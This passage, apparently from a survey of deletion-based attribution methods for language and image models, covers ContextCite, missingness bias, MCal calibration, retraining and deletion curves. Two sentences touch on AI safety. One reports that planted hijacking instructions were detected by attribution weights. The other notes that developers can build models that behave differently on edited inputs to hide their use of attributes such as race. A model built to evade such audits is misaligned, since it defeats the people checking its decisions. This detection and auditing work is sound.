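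Yuan and colleagues therefore score the reasoning and the answer together. One of their examples, which uses the model's internal signals instead of deletions, shows how much influence can pass through the reasoning. The relevant evidence in a photograph was an officer's cap, which ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct influence on the answer. It ranked second once they added the influence that passed through reasoning words such as "wearing" and "badge".

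### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method for tracing a model's statement to the passages behind it with far fewer runs than leave-one-out. The question and the response stay fixed, and the features are usually the sentences of the supplied documents. The method works as follows:

1. Keep or delete each sentence at random, with equal probability.
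2. Run the model on what is left and record the probability p of the original response.
3. Convert p to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear formula better.
4. Repeat, typically 32 to 256 times.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. The weights are the attribution.

With y_i for the log-odds in run i, and v_ij equal to 1 if sentence j was present in that run, the fit chooses weights w and a constant b to minimise

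Σ_i (y_i − b − Σ_j w_j · v_ij)² + λ · Σ_j |w_j|

The last term is the LASSO penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The method is close to LIME with every altered input counted equally. It can work with few runs because most statements depend on few sentences. In one example, a Llama model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Thirty-two removals were enough to find the two sentences mainly responsible, and deleting both changed the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects.

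Cohen-Wang and colleagues check the fit by drawing new random removals, adding up the weights of the sentences that remain in each, and comparing the ranking of these totals with the ranking of the actual probabilities. A high rank correlation means that the weights predict the effects of deletions not used in the fit. Users can run this check on their own prompts. The main results still need to be confirmed by deletions from the intact prompt, as with ProxySPEX, the tree-based method for finding interactions.

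The tests of ContextCite used two small models from 2024 and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news summaries. With only 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out. By definition, leave-one-out ranks first the single sentence whose deletion lowers the score most, so any real advantage over it must come from groups of sentences.

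ContextCite looks for the sentences that caused a model to make a statement, even if those sentences don't support it, so a sentence the model misread should still get a high weight. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used these weights to help a model check its own answers. The model judged their correctness more accurately when it saw only the highest-weighted sentences than when it saw the whole context. The researchers also planted instructions in documents to hijack the model's response, and the planted text received the highest weight more than 95 per cent of the time.

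Later work has adapted the method and shown its limits. *SelfCite* (2025) describes how to turn the weights into citations by selecting a subset of sentences. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) extended LIME and SHAP to long prompts and written answers, with explanations at several levels of detail. ProxySPEX captures interactions between sentences, which a linear formula leaves out.

*Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to conversations with AI agents. The median conversation in one collection had 77 sentences, but the limit was 64 removals. With fewer results than unknown weights, many sets of weights fit equally well, and the penalty favors a sparse one. This is risky when as many as twenty sentences matter, though harmless when only two do. The 64 runs also take more computation than attention-based methods, which need only one run.

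### Checking attributions against known use of the prompt

Most tests of these methods use further deletions. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2026) instead uses prompts for which the model's answer shows where it got the information. One passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have used the passage, while one that answers "Newport" relied on what it learned in training.

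The study ran token-by-token leave-one-out on five models with up to 7 billion parameters, replacing each token with the padding token. Leave-one-out ranked second of four methods overall, behind one that uses the attention of the internal component most responsible for the answer. Its five highest scores typically removed only about 20 per cent of the uncertainty over whether a model had used its memory or a passage that conflicted with it. Results also varied widely between models and datasets.

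Leave-one-out did worse on long prompts. When two long passages gave different answers, it tended to attribute the model's answer to the later one, even when the model had used the earlier one. Swapping the passages did not remove the bias. Sun and colleagues suspect that the padding token disturbs the model and that scoring only the first token of the answer adds noise. These results are a reason to delete whole passages before trusting a ranking of tokens.

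### Gaps in a model that predicts the next token

Models such as BERT were trained to fill in blanks, so text with a marked gap resembles their training data. Most current language models are instead trained to predict the next token from intact text, and they have no token that marks a missing word. Deleting a word also changes the context for every later prediction. If the answer changes, the cause may be the loss of the word or the unusual text that remains.

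Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured that strangeness on two versions of Gemma-2b, a small next-token model. One version was trained further on the task, and the other was a general version trained to follow instructions. They altered 10 to 50 per cent of the tokens in film-review sentences, starting with those that leave-one-out ranked highest. They counted an altered sentence as out-of-distribution if the model gave it a lower likelihood than it gave 99 per cent of the original sentences. The table shows the percentage of altered sentences that were out-of-distribution.

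| What happened to the tokens | Model trained on the task | Instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 2.3 | 32.8 |
| Replaced by the unknown-word token | 1.8 | 97.3 |
| Replaced by a mask token | 0.5 | 93.3 |
| Attention to them blocked | 0.1 | 62.6 |
| Rewritten by another language model | 0.9 to 2.0 | 1.3 to 10.9 |

For testing a general-purpose model, plain deletion is much safer here than a special token. It is not reliably safe, since the figure for deletion rose to 81.4 per cent when the tokens were chosen with SHAP. The low figures for the task-trained model are ambiguous. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain that training on one task makes a model less sensitive to changes of style, so its likelihoods may no longer reflect the damage. The experiment included no model trained with masks, so it supports only half of the comparison between models trained with and without them.

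They propose rewriting the important words instead of removing them. They trained a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. To score an attribution method, they mask the 10 per cent of tokens it ranks highest and use the editor to fill the gaps so that the text fits the classifier's second-choice label. If the classifier's decision doesn't change, they mask another 10 per cent, up to half the text. A better attribution method should change the decision with fewer masked tokens.

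With one of the editors, leave-one-out needed an average of 35.5 per cent of the tokens on the task-trained model, and a random ranking needed 44.6 per cent. On the instruction-following model the figures were closer, at 40.8 and 44.8 per cent, and on news topics no method consistently beat a random ranking. The three editors produced largely similar rankings of the attribution methods for both models, whereas the other replacements produced conflicting rankings for the instruction-following model.

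However, fluent rewriting tests something different from deletion. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" removes praise and adds criticism, so a flip shows that the classifier responds to the word in that position, but not that removing the praise alone would have changed the decision. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may exploit the classifier's shortcuts.

### Keeping the amount of text equal

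Comparisons between attribution methods can also mislead when the methods remove different amounts of text. One popular kind of test keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, so a method with higher scores keeps more of the prompt. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that on film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while several gradient-based methods kept about 20. The random scores then got 0.132 on a measure of sufficiency, compared with 0.089 for the best established method.

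Their correction raises every score s_i to a power α, chosen so that the average over the m tokens equals a target π:

(1/m) · Σ_i s_i^α = π

For example, α = 0.5 turns scores of 0.81 and 0.25 into 0.9 and 0.5. The order stays the same, but the expected share of tokens kept rises from 53 to 70 per cent. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5 to 95 per cent and compare the areas under the resulting curves.

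When the amount of text was controlled, random scores fell to last place on average at choosing what to keep, for both a Llama and a Mistral model. They still beat three of the eight attribution methods at choosing what to remove on one model, and two on the other. A new method by Huang and Chan was best at choosing what to remove on both models, but no method was clearly best at choosing what to keep. In the keeping test, the methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. Huang and Chan could not tell whether that much context is necessary for the models or whether the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order.

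The test removes a token by setting its embedding to zero, which still produces unnatural input. Huang and Chan also describe a version that keeps the model's attention fixed as it was for the intact prompt. This version measures only the effect of losing the removed tokens' content, while the ordinary version also includes the effect of the model shifting its attention in response to the removal.

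### What counts as a feature

Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract* that many disagreements about language models come from unstated choices, not from the attribution methods. In a classifier, the features are the parts of the input. In a model that writes one token at a time, each token is first an output and then an input to everything that follows, so whether it counts as a feature depends on the question.

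Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If the question is why "noir" was the likely next word, "Le chien est" is part of the answer, because it leaves room for an adjective. If the question is which part of the prompt explains the meaning of "noir", the answer is "black", and the French words should not compete for credit. Nguyen proposes that every attribution state five things, which together form its contract:

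- the score, such as a logit or a log-probability
- what stays fixed
- the output to be explained, such as one token or a whole passage
- the process by which the model generates text
- the features that can receive credit

In practice, investigators risk committing what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. For example, an investigator finds an invented name in a summary and computes attributions for it over the source document and the summary so far. The words just before the name receive most of the credit. The investigator concludes that the document played no part, although the calculation explained only the next word. To find out which parts of the document led to the name, the investigator should compute attributions only for the document's words and hold the earlier part of the summary fixed.

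Nguyen measured the effect with Integrated Gradients on 120 short factual questions. The model's own earlier words received 29 per cent of the total attribution, the question 25 per cent, and the template markers 36 per cent, much of it on a single marker at the start of the text. When Nguyen held the earlier words fixed and excluded them from attribution, about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed.

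Switching the score between logit, log-probability and probability also reordered the tokens. For leave-one-out, only a switch to or from the raw logit can change the order.

Models that generate text by diffusion widen the choice further. They start from fully masked or noisy text and refine it in stages, so there may be no "next" token. After "The capital of France is", such a model might first produce "city" and later "Paris". An investigator could attribute "Paris" to words in the prompt, to the intermediate "city", or to the stage at which "Paris" appeared.

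The contract implies that a deletion test should remove only the eligible features and measure the score that the explanation is meant to explain. The argument explains why two careful tests of the same answer can disagree, but it does not establish which contract is right for a given purpose. Nguyen's measurements also come from one attribution method and mainly two models.

### A misleading hint, removed by word and by sentence

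The following example uses invented scores. A prompt asks a model to label the review "Slow but wonderful and moving" as positive or negative, and adds the hint "The answer is negative, so choose negative." The model answers "negative". Words in the review and the hint can be deleted, while the instruction and the chat template stay fixed. The score is the probability of "negative" divided by the combined probability of the two labels.

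| Removed | Share for "negative" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.90 | |
| "slow" | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| first "negative" in the hint | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| second "negative" in the hint | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| both | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| the whole hint | 0.05 | 0.85 |

Leave-one-out by word ranks "slow" first, so the model appears to have read the review harshly. Leave-one-out by sentence shows that the hint determined the label. The word-level test misses this because deleting one "negative" leaves the other, which is enough to produce the same label.

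Removing both words leaves "The answer is, so choose", which is hard to interpret. Suppose the raw probabilities are then 0.27 for "negative", 0.33 for "positive" and 0.40 for other words. The model is partly failing to give a label. Deleting the whole sentence avoids the fragment. Replacing it with a neutral sentence of similar length would test whether the sentence's content mattered or only the presence of extra text.

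### Asking the model to predict the result

A model might be able to report such an effect without anyone deleting the hint. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They added a hint such as "Hint: A", with the letter chosen at random, and ran the model Qwen3-8B with and without it. The answer changed in roughly half the cases. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the new answer would be.

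| Model making the prediction | Both parts right, per cent | New answer right, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4 | 90.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained the same way | 58.1 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9 | 35.3 |

The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6 per cent of the time. When the answer did change, the model named the new answer in 10.3 per cent of cases. Asking this model whether a hint mattered would therefore have been badly misleading.

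A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, while Llama has to predict the answer of a different model. This could explain the trained copy's lead over Llama, which Li and colleagues instead interpret as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. The result shows that the copy predicts the outcome of a deletion well, but not that it can observe how the hint affected the answer.

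The training also used only one form of hint, so how well the skill would carry over to a misleading sentence buried in a long document is uncertain. Li and colleagues advise checking such predictions against direct experiments when the stakes are high. Checking a single suspected hint takes one more run of the model.

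## Telling lost evidence from damage to the input

An image classifier correctly labels a brain scan "tumor", and gives the same label when shown only some of the relevant parts. When black squares cover irrelevant areas and leave the tumour in view, the label changes to "healthy". *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) uses this scan to show how a deletion test can mislead. An investigator who assumed that lost evidence caused the change would conclude that the classifier had used healthy tissue as evidence of a tumour.

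Researchers disagree about whether anyone can separate the effect of the lost content from the effect of an unfamiliar input.

### Hooker's objection and Hase's answer

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that, without retraining, nobody can tell whether a drop in performance comes from lost information or from artefacts outside the training distribution. Their method, ROAR, retrains the model on the edited inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it.

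Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, answer that there is no ambiguity when the question is about one trained model. If replacing some features changed the output, the replacement caused the change. What would have happened if such inputs had been familiar is a question about a different model, one trained differently.

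Hase and colleagues object to unusual inputs for another reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data about which features are evidence for each class. On inputs unlike the training data, the output depends much more on design choices and on the random seed, which fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples. The explanation then gives people a different kind of information than they expect. Hase and colleagues call this "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

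Their example is a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Deleting a word here means replacing the whole input with the mask token, so the score after the deletion is always the classifier's score for that token, which never appeared in its sentiment training. Suppose two versions trained from different seeds both give "wonderful" a score of 0.95, but one gives the mask token 0.90 and the other 0.20. The drop is 0.05 in the first version and 0.75 in the second, although both learned the same thing about "wonderful". Ranking the words by drop would still give the same order as ranking them by score in this case, because each version subtracts the same number from every word's score.

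Hase and colleagues are right that the edit as a whole caused the drop. But an investigator can change one part of the edit at a time, for example by covering the tumour in grey instead of black, or by covering healthy tissue instead of the tumour. The investigator can therefore answer Hooker and colleagues' question at least roughly for a single trained model, without retraining it.

### Five ways to remove a word

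Hase and colleagues measured how much different replacements for removed tokens disrupt a text classifier. They trained ten versions each of BERT and RoBERTa on the SNLI sentence-pair task and on film reviews. They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens, using five replacement methods, and compared the models' accuracy. Every method removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy between two methods had to come from the replacement.

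| Replacement | What happens to a removed token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attention | The other tokens receive no information from it | Among the best two |
| Mask token | The mask token takes its place | Among the best two |
| Plain deletion | It disappears and the text gets shorter | Up to 4.72 points below blocked attention (RoBERTa, film reviews) |
| Zero embedding | Its internal numbers become zero | Up to 10.45 points below the mask token (BERT, film reviews) |
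| Likely substitutes | A language model proposes words, and the classifier's outputs are averaged | Often more than 10 points below the best |

The last row is surprising, because likely substitutes are meant to keep the text natural. But Kim and colleagues' version of the method replaced one word at a time, while this test removed up to four-fifths of the text. A language model filling in most of a film review may well add praise or criticism that the original did not contain. The result can be fluent and still mislead the classifier, so accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange an input is.

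The ranking of these methods also depends on the model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that plain deletion disrupted an instruction-following model far less than a mask token or blocked attention did, which was not true of BERT or RoBERTa.

### Training on masked inputs

The choice of replacement mattered much less once the classifier was trained on incomplete texts. In Hase and colleagues' method, Counterfactual Training, each training batch includes a second copy of every text with the same label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its tokens. On SNLI, this raised BERT's accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between replacements. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

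Explanations of the newly trained models often scored worse. Hase and colleagues measured comprehensiveness (the drop in confidence when the chosen words are removed) and sufficiency (the drop when only those words are kept), averaging each over several numbers of words. On a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the best comprehensiveness that random search found fell from 55.8 points for the ordinary model to 31.6 for the newly trained one. On SNLI, the best sufficiency rose from −1.5 to 15.4, where lower is better. The first score is negative because the ordinary model was slightly more confident with only the kept words than with the whole text.

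Hase and colleagues explain that strange inputs make these measures easier to optimise, because subsets that push an ordinary model's confidence close to 0 or 1 are easier to find. The same weakness lets an unconstrained mask lower a picture's score without hiding the evidence. The classifier trained on fragments may also have worse comprehensiveness scores because it has learned to use more of the text, so its predictions really do depend less on any few words. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, but in either case the ordinary model's better scores are no reason to prefer it.

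The same experiments raise doubts about LIME. They compared it with random search, which tries random subsets of the allowed size and keeps the one with the best score. Each method had a typical budget of 1,000 passes through the model. The 10 comparisons covered five datasets, each with an ordinary BERT and one trained on masked inputs. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of the 10, by up to 21.5 points, but LIME did better on comprehensiveness in 7.

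Only Parallel Local Search, which Hase and colleagues introduced, consistently beat random search. It starts from ten random subsets, tries small changes to each, and keeps only the changes that improve the score. The comparison favours both searches over LIME because they directly optimise the quantity being measured, while LIME estimates average effects and then picks the words with the highest values. The results are good evidence that a search using 1,000 runs can often find a better sufficient subset than LIME's top words, but not that LIME's averages are wrong.

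### Measuring missingness bias

An investigator cannot average missingness bias away over many inputs, because the damage to the input pushes predictions towards particular classes rather than in random directions. In the scans that Sridhar and colleagues examined, black squares moved predictions towards "healthy", even when the squares did not cover the central areas most likely to contain a tumour.

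They measure the bias by counting how often the model predicts each class. Let p_c be the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q_c the share after random features have been masked. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

bias = Σ_c q_c · ln(q_c / p_c)

Suppose a model labels half of the intact scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but labels 90 per cent of the masked ones "healthy". The bias is then

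0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.37 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the shares had stayed the same, the bias would be zero.

The measure can miss changes in predictions. If masking turned every "tumour" prediction into "healthy" and vice versa, the shares would still be equal and the measured bias would be zero.

The measure can also indicate bias where there is none. Suppose 60 per cent of scans are healthy and we mask every scan completely. The best guess is then always "healthy", with a probability of 0.6. The measure counts only the top label, so it compares 100 per cent with 60 per cent and returns ln(1/0.6) = 0.51 nats, more than in the first example. Averaging the model's probabilities instead of counting its labels avoids this, because the average stays at 0.6 and the divergence is zero.

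### Dropping patches instead of painting over them

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, where they compared two ways of removing patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For ResNet-50, they painted the patches black, because convolutional networks like it slide small filters across a picture and need a value at every point.

A vision transformer can process an image with parts missing because it cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, labels each with its position and processes them as a set of tokens. Jain and colleagues used ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters. They left out the tokens for the removed patches and passed on the rest with their original positions.

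When Jain and colleagues removed a random half of the patches, ResNet-50's predictions became concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which are reasonable labels for a grid of black squares. ViT-S's predictions stayed spread roughly evenly over the classes. They measured this spread with entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally common. If the classes start out equally common, as they nearly do here, the fall in entropy equals the divergence defined above.

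With 25 per cent of a photograph masked, ResNet-50's new labels were already largely unrelated to its original ones. Masking the least noticeable patches first also changed its labels quickly. When ViT-S's label changed, the new one was usually related, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm.

This comparison changes both the network and the removal method. Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with patches painted black, and ViT-S was still much less biased than ResNet-50. Much of its advantage therefore comes from the network or its training. Dropping the patches instead of painting them black reduced the bias further.

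The bias carried over into explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 altered versions of each picture, using eight colours to cover the removed patches. For ResNet-50, LIME's top-ranked patches for two colours agreed hardly more than random lists would. They then deleted the top-ranked patches according to four explanations: the network's own, one from a network of the same design trained with another seed, one from the other type of network, and a random one. ResNet-50's labels changed at about the same rate under all four. ViT-S's labels changed fastest under its own explanation and second fastest under the one from the network of the same design, as one would expect if the explanations reflected the network.

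Masks from the deletion game did no better than random ones on ResNet-50 either. However, Jain and colleagues optimised them with black as the replacement, while Fong and Vedaldi used blur. In a separate test, blur caused less bias than flat colours did, though people could still roughly recognise fully blurred pictures. The result is a reason to avoid black patches in the deletion game, but it is little evidence against the published version.

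Dropping patches has practical limits. Each patch is either present or absent, so an investigator cannot adjust a mask gradually by following the gradient. If a region covers only part of a patch, the whole patch must still be removed. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2023) offers a finer alternative for convolutional networks. Its method carries the mask through the network and pads the gaps at every layer, so that the filters respond mainly to what remains. With this method, ResNet-50 still labelled more than 70 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly when up to half of the picture was removed in random patches.

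It is less clear that vision transformers need no extra training. Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with half of the patches missing. ResNet-50 became much more stable, while ViT-S behaved about as before, so they concluded that ViT-S didn't need retraining. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) disagree in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*. They point out that an image with missing tokens still differs from the training data, and they found that training with random masks is important for handling partial information properly.

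Jain and colleagues mostly checked whether the top label changed, while Covert, Kim and Lee used a stricter test that compared all the class probabilities with those for the full image. Anyone who measures a deletion effect by the change in class probabilities needs the stricter test.

### Correcting the outputs

Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, and outsiders usually can't do it at all. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model as it is and correct its logits z with a linear formula:

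corrected logits = W·z + b

W holds one weight for each pair of classes and b adds a constant to each class, so a brain-scan model with four classes needs only 20 numbers. The method, called MCal, fits these numbers by masking random features in many inputs, then adjusting W and b until the corrected output for each masked copy gives a high probability to the label the model gave the intact input. In one set of tests, every fit took five seconds or less. Because the bias grows as more features are removed, Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share of missing features.

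They tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. The figures below are the remaining bias, in nats, for four of these datasets. "Built-in handling" means blocking attention to the missing parts or, for the table of breast cancer records, using the model's own support for missing values.

| Data | No correction | Built-in handling | Retraining | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.140 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
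| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.150 | 0.0267 | 0.0088 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.161 | 0.027 | 0.170 | 0.0009 |
| Breast cancer records | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.0057 | 0.00002 |

MCal left the least bias on seven of the eight datasets, and retraining left the least on the brain scans. The comparison favors MCal because it used a separate correction for each share of missing features, while each retrained model had to handle all the shares. When MCal used one correction for all shares, it typically did worse than retraining.

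The table also shows a limit of Jain and colleagues' result. For these two sets of medical images, blocking attention to the missing patches barely reduced the bias or made it slightly worse.

MCal also changed the explanations. On the brain scans, the patches that LIME and SHAP ranked highest better preserved the prediction on their own. In an exam question about a drug's side effects, MCal made "hematuria", a typical sign of the right answer, more important to GPT-4o mini's choice. That makes the explanation more plausible, but Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that its faithfulness needs further testing.

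### When the correction hides a real loss

MCal is fitted to restore the original answer even when the mask has removed the evidence for it. If a random mask covers the whole tumour, for example, the fit still rewards the answer "tumour".

That target is more reasonable than it sounds, and Covert, Kim and Lee use a similar one when they train a vision transformer on masked pictures to reproduce the original model's probabilities. At best, such a model averages the original model's answers over all complete pictures that fit the visible patches, as conditional sampling does. When the tumour is covered, an ideal model of this kind should give a probability close to the usual rate of tumours in such scans.

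MCal is much further from this ideal because it receives only the logits, not the image, so two edits that produce the same logits get the same correction. Suppose 100 of the masked scans used in the fitting have log-odds of −1 for "tumour", a probability of 0.27. Of these, 80 had the label "tumour" when intact, and the tumour is still visible in 70 of them and covered in 10. A correction that fits these scans well raises the probability to about 0.80 for all 100.

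Suppose an investigator covers the tumour in a new scan that scored 0.95, and the log-odds again come out at −1. The probability falls by 0.68 without the correction but by only 0.15 with it, which makes the tumour seem to have mattered little. Covering healthy tissue could have produced the same log-odds and the same corrected score, so no correction that uses only the outputs can distinguish the two cases.

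For a model with two classes and a single log-odds output, the correction multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. As long as the first number is positive, deletions of equal size stay in the same order, so the correction can change how large their effects look but not which one is largest.

MCal is therefore most useful for removing a general lean towards one class before comparing deletions of different sizes. An investigator who uses it should report each drop with and without the correction. MCal needs the logits, which many web services don't provide, and it can overfit when there are many classes. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) address a related problem in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*. They found that models systematically give unreliable probabilities on inputs edited for explanations, and their method,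 ReCalX, recalibrates those probabilities so that confidence matches accuracy more closely.

### Does a retrained model still explain the deployed one?

Retraining lets the model use the whole input, so it can learn differences that correcting the outputs misses. But retraining produces a new model, and Jain and colleagues warn that an explanation based on it may not hold for the original.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem with retraining. The retrained model learns from whatever useful information is left in the edited data, including information the original model never used. Suppose a spam filter relies on links, although the sender's address would identify spam equally well. If someone removes the links and retrains the filter, it learns to use the address and remains accurate. The links then seem unimportant,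 even though the original filter would fail without them.

As a compromise, Cai and colleagues freeze most of the model and retrain only its final layer, which turns internal features into class scores. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also reduces the problem, because the frozen layers cannot learn to detect anything new, but the final layer could still start using a feature that the original model detected and ignored.

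Defenders of training on masked inputs reply that people should deploy the retrained model itself. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, develop this idea for RoBERTa. During fine-tuning, they leave half of each batch intact and mask a random share of each text in the other half, anywhere from none to all of it. Investigators can then run their deletions on the model that makes the decisions instead of a substitute.

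Across 16 datasets and five seeds, the models were as accurate on complete texts as models given ordinary fine-tuning, but they needed roughly twice as many rounds of training. On two artificial tasks, some runs of the larger RoBERTa were unstable.

Madsen and colleagues also checked that masked texts had become familiar to the models trained on them. When every token is masked, only the length of the text is left, so a sensible classifier should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. The models trained on masked texts reached this level, but ordinary models fell below it. In a statistical test of the models' internal signals, masked texts were consistently compatible with the training data only after the new fine-tuning. Such a test can reveal unfamiliar inputs, but an input that passes may still be unfamiliar.

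Leave-one-out relies on masking, so it benefits from this fine-tuning. On film reviews, masking words in the order given by leave-one-out lowered accuracy much more than masking them at random. The area between the two accuracy curves was 51.6 points, compared with 12.2 for an ordinary gradient method. Madsen and colleagues could not validly run the same measurement without the fine-tuning, so they could not show directly how much the fine-tuning had improved the explanations.

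The reply works for anyone who is still choosing how to train a model, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a decision that an ordinary model has already made. The auditor can use a retrained copy only to choose which deletions to test on the original. Developers can also build models to behave differently on edited inputs, which can hide the use of attributes such as race.

### Checks for a single result

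The most direct check is to cover the region of interest, then several other regions of the same size and shape that should not matter, and compare the drops in probability. Repeating this with a second replacement shows whether the first caused the damage. In the invented example below, a classifier gives an intact scan a 0.95 probability of "tumour".

| Area covered | Probability with black | Probability with mid-grey |
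|---|---|---|
| The tumour | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Ten areas of healthy tissue, one at a time (average) | 0.30 | 0.93 |

Covering any region with a black square lowers the score, and covering the tumour lowers it only 0.10 more than covering healthy tissue. That difference does not measure the tumour's effect, because the black square alone removes most of the score and leaves little for the loss of the tumour to lower. The black test is therefore nearly useless. Covering healthy tissue with grey lowers the score by 0.02, while covering the tumour with grey lowers it by 0.70, which is good evidence that the classifier relies on the tumour region.

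If healthy tissue had mattered under both replacements, damage would no longer be the most likely explanation. The classifier might use that tissue, perhaps as a sign of which hospital made the scan. The investigator should therefore look at the individual drops for the ten areas as well as their average. One large drop among nine small ones suggests that the classifier uses something in that area, while ten similar drops suggest that the square itself is causing them.

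Another check is to mask the entire input and see which class the model chooses. If that class is "healthy" and every deletion moves the score towards "healthy", these shifts may partly reflect the model's default answer. Averaging the class probabilities over a few hundred randomly masked inputs shows whether the model generally favours that class when parts of the input are missing.

Anyone who can train the model should repeat the test on several versions that differ only in their random seed. Hase and colleagues used ten seeds and Madsen and colleagues used five. If the versions agree on the intact scan but the drop from covering the tumour ranges from 0.1 to 0.7, the size of any one drop is weak evidence of what the model learned from the training data. The drops may vary because masked scans are unfamiliar to the model, or because the versions learned to rely on different evidence,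 as Carter and colleagues suggest for their networks. Briefly training the versions on masked inputs can help distinguish these causes. If the drops then converge, the variation was probably due to unfamiliar inputs, though the extra training may itself have made the versions more alike.

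## Scoring explanations with deletion and insertion curves

Researchers can also use deletion to score explanations, including those produced by other methods. Suppose one heatmap highlights a dog's head and another highlights its legs. An investigator can delete each region and prefer the heatmap whose region lowers the classifier's score more. Researchers rely on this test because they have no known correct explanation to compare against. As Cai and colleagues point out, judging an explanation properly would require the knowledge of the model that the explanation is meant to provide.

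### From flipped pixels to areas

Wojciech Samek and colleagues gave the test its usual form for images, known as pixel flipping. They ranked regions of a picture by claimed importance, removed them in that order and measured how the output changed. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, give the formula for the common summary, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). If s_0 is the score for the intact input and s_k the score after the k top-ranked features have gone, then for L removals

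AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) · Σ_{k=1..L} (s_0 − s_k),

averaged over many inputs. A higher value is better, because a good ranking makes the score fall early.

Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, instead used the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, and the area under the insertion curve, where higher is better. With n equal steps and straight lines between the measurements, either area is

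area = (1/n) · Σ_{k=1..n} (s_{k−1} + s_k) / 2.

In the following example with invented scores, two explanations rank the same four tokens differently.

| Tokens deleted | Score, explanation A | Score, explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Deletion area | 0.30 | 0.475 |
| AOPC | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The deletion area is (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.30 for A and (0.85 + 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.15) / 4 = 0.475 for B. A scores better on both measures.

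A single area can hide odd behaviour in the curve. Scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 also give 0.30, although the first deletion almost erases the score and the second restores much of it. Areas are also hard to compare between papers because their definitions differ. Some papers add up the scores after each removal without dividing by the number of steps, which would give 0.8 for A and 1.5 for B.

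DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought the test to text with a benchmark of seven datasets. They score explanations by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the drops when the chosen words go and when only those words stay. Many methods give every word a number instead of choosing a set, so DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words as sets R_1 to R_5, with R_0 empty, and average:

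comprehensiveness = (1/6) · Σ_{k=0..5} [s(x) − s(x without R_k)]

For sufficiency, "R_k alone" replaces "x without R_k", and a lower value is better. Random rankings are also scored for reference. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random rankings.

### The home advantage of deletion methods

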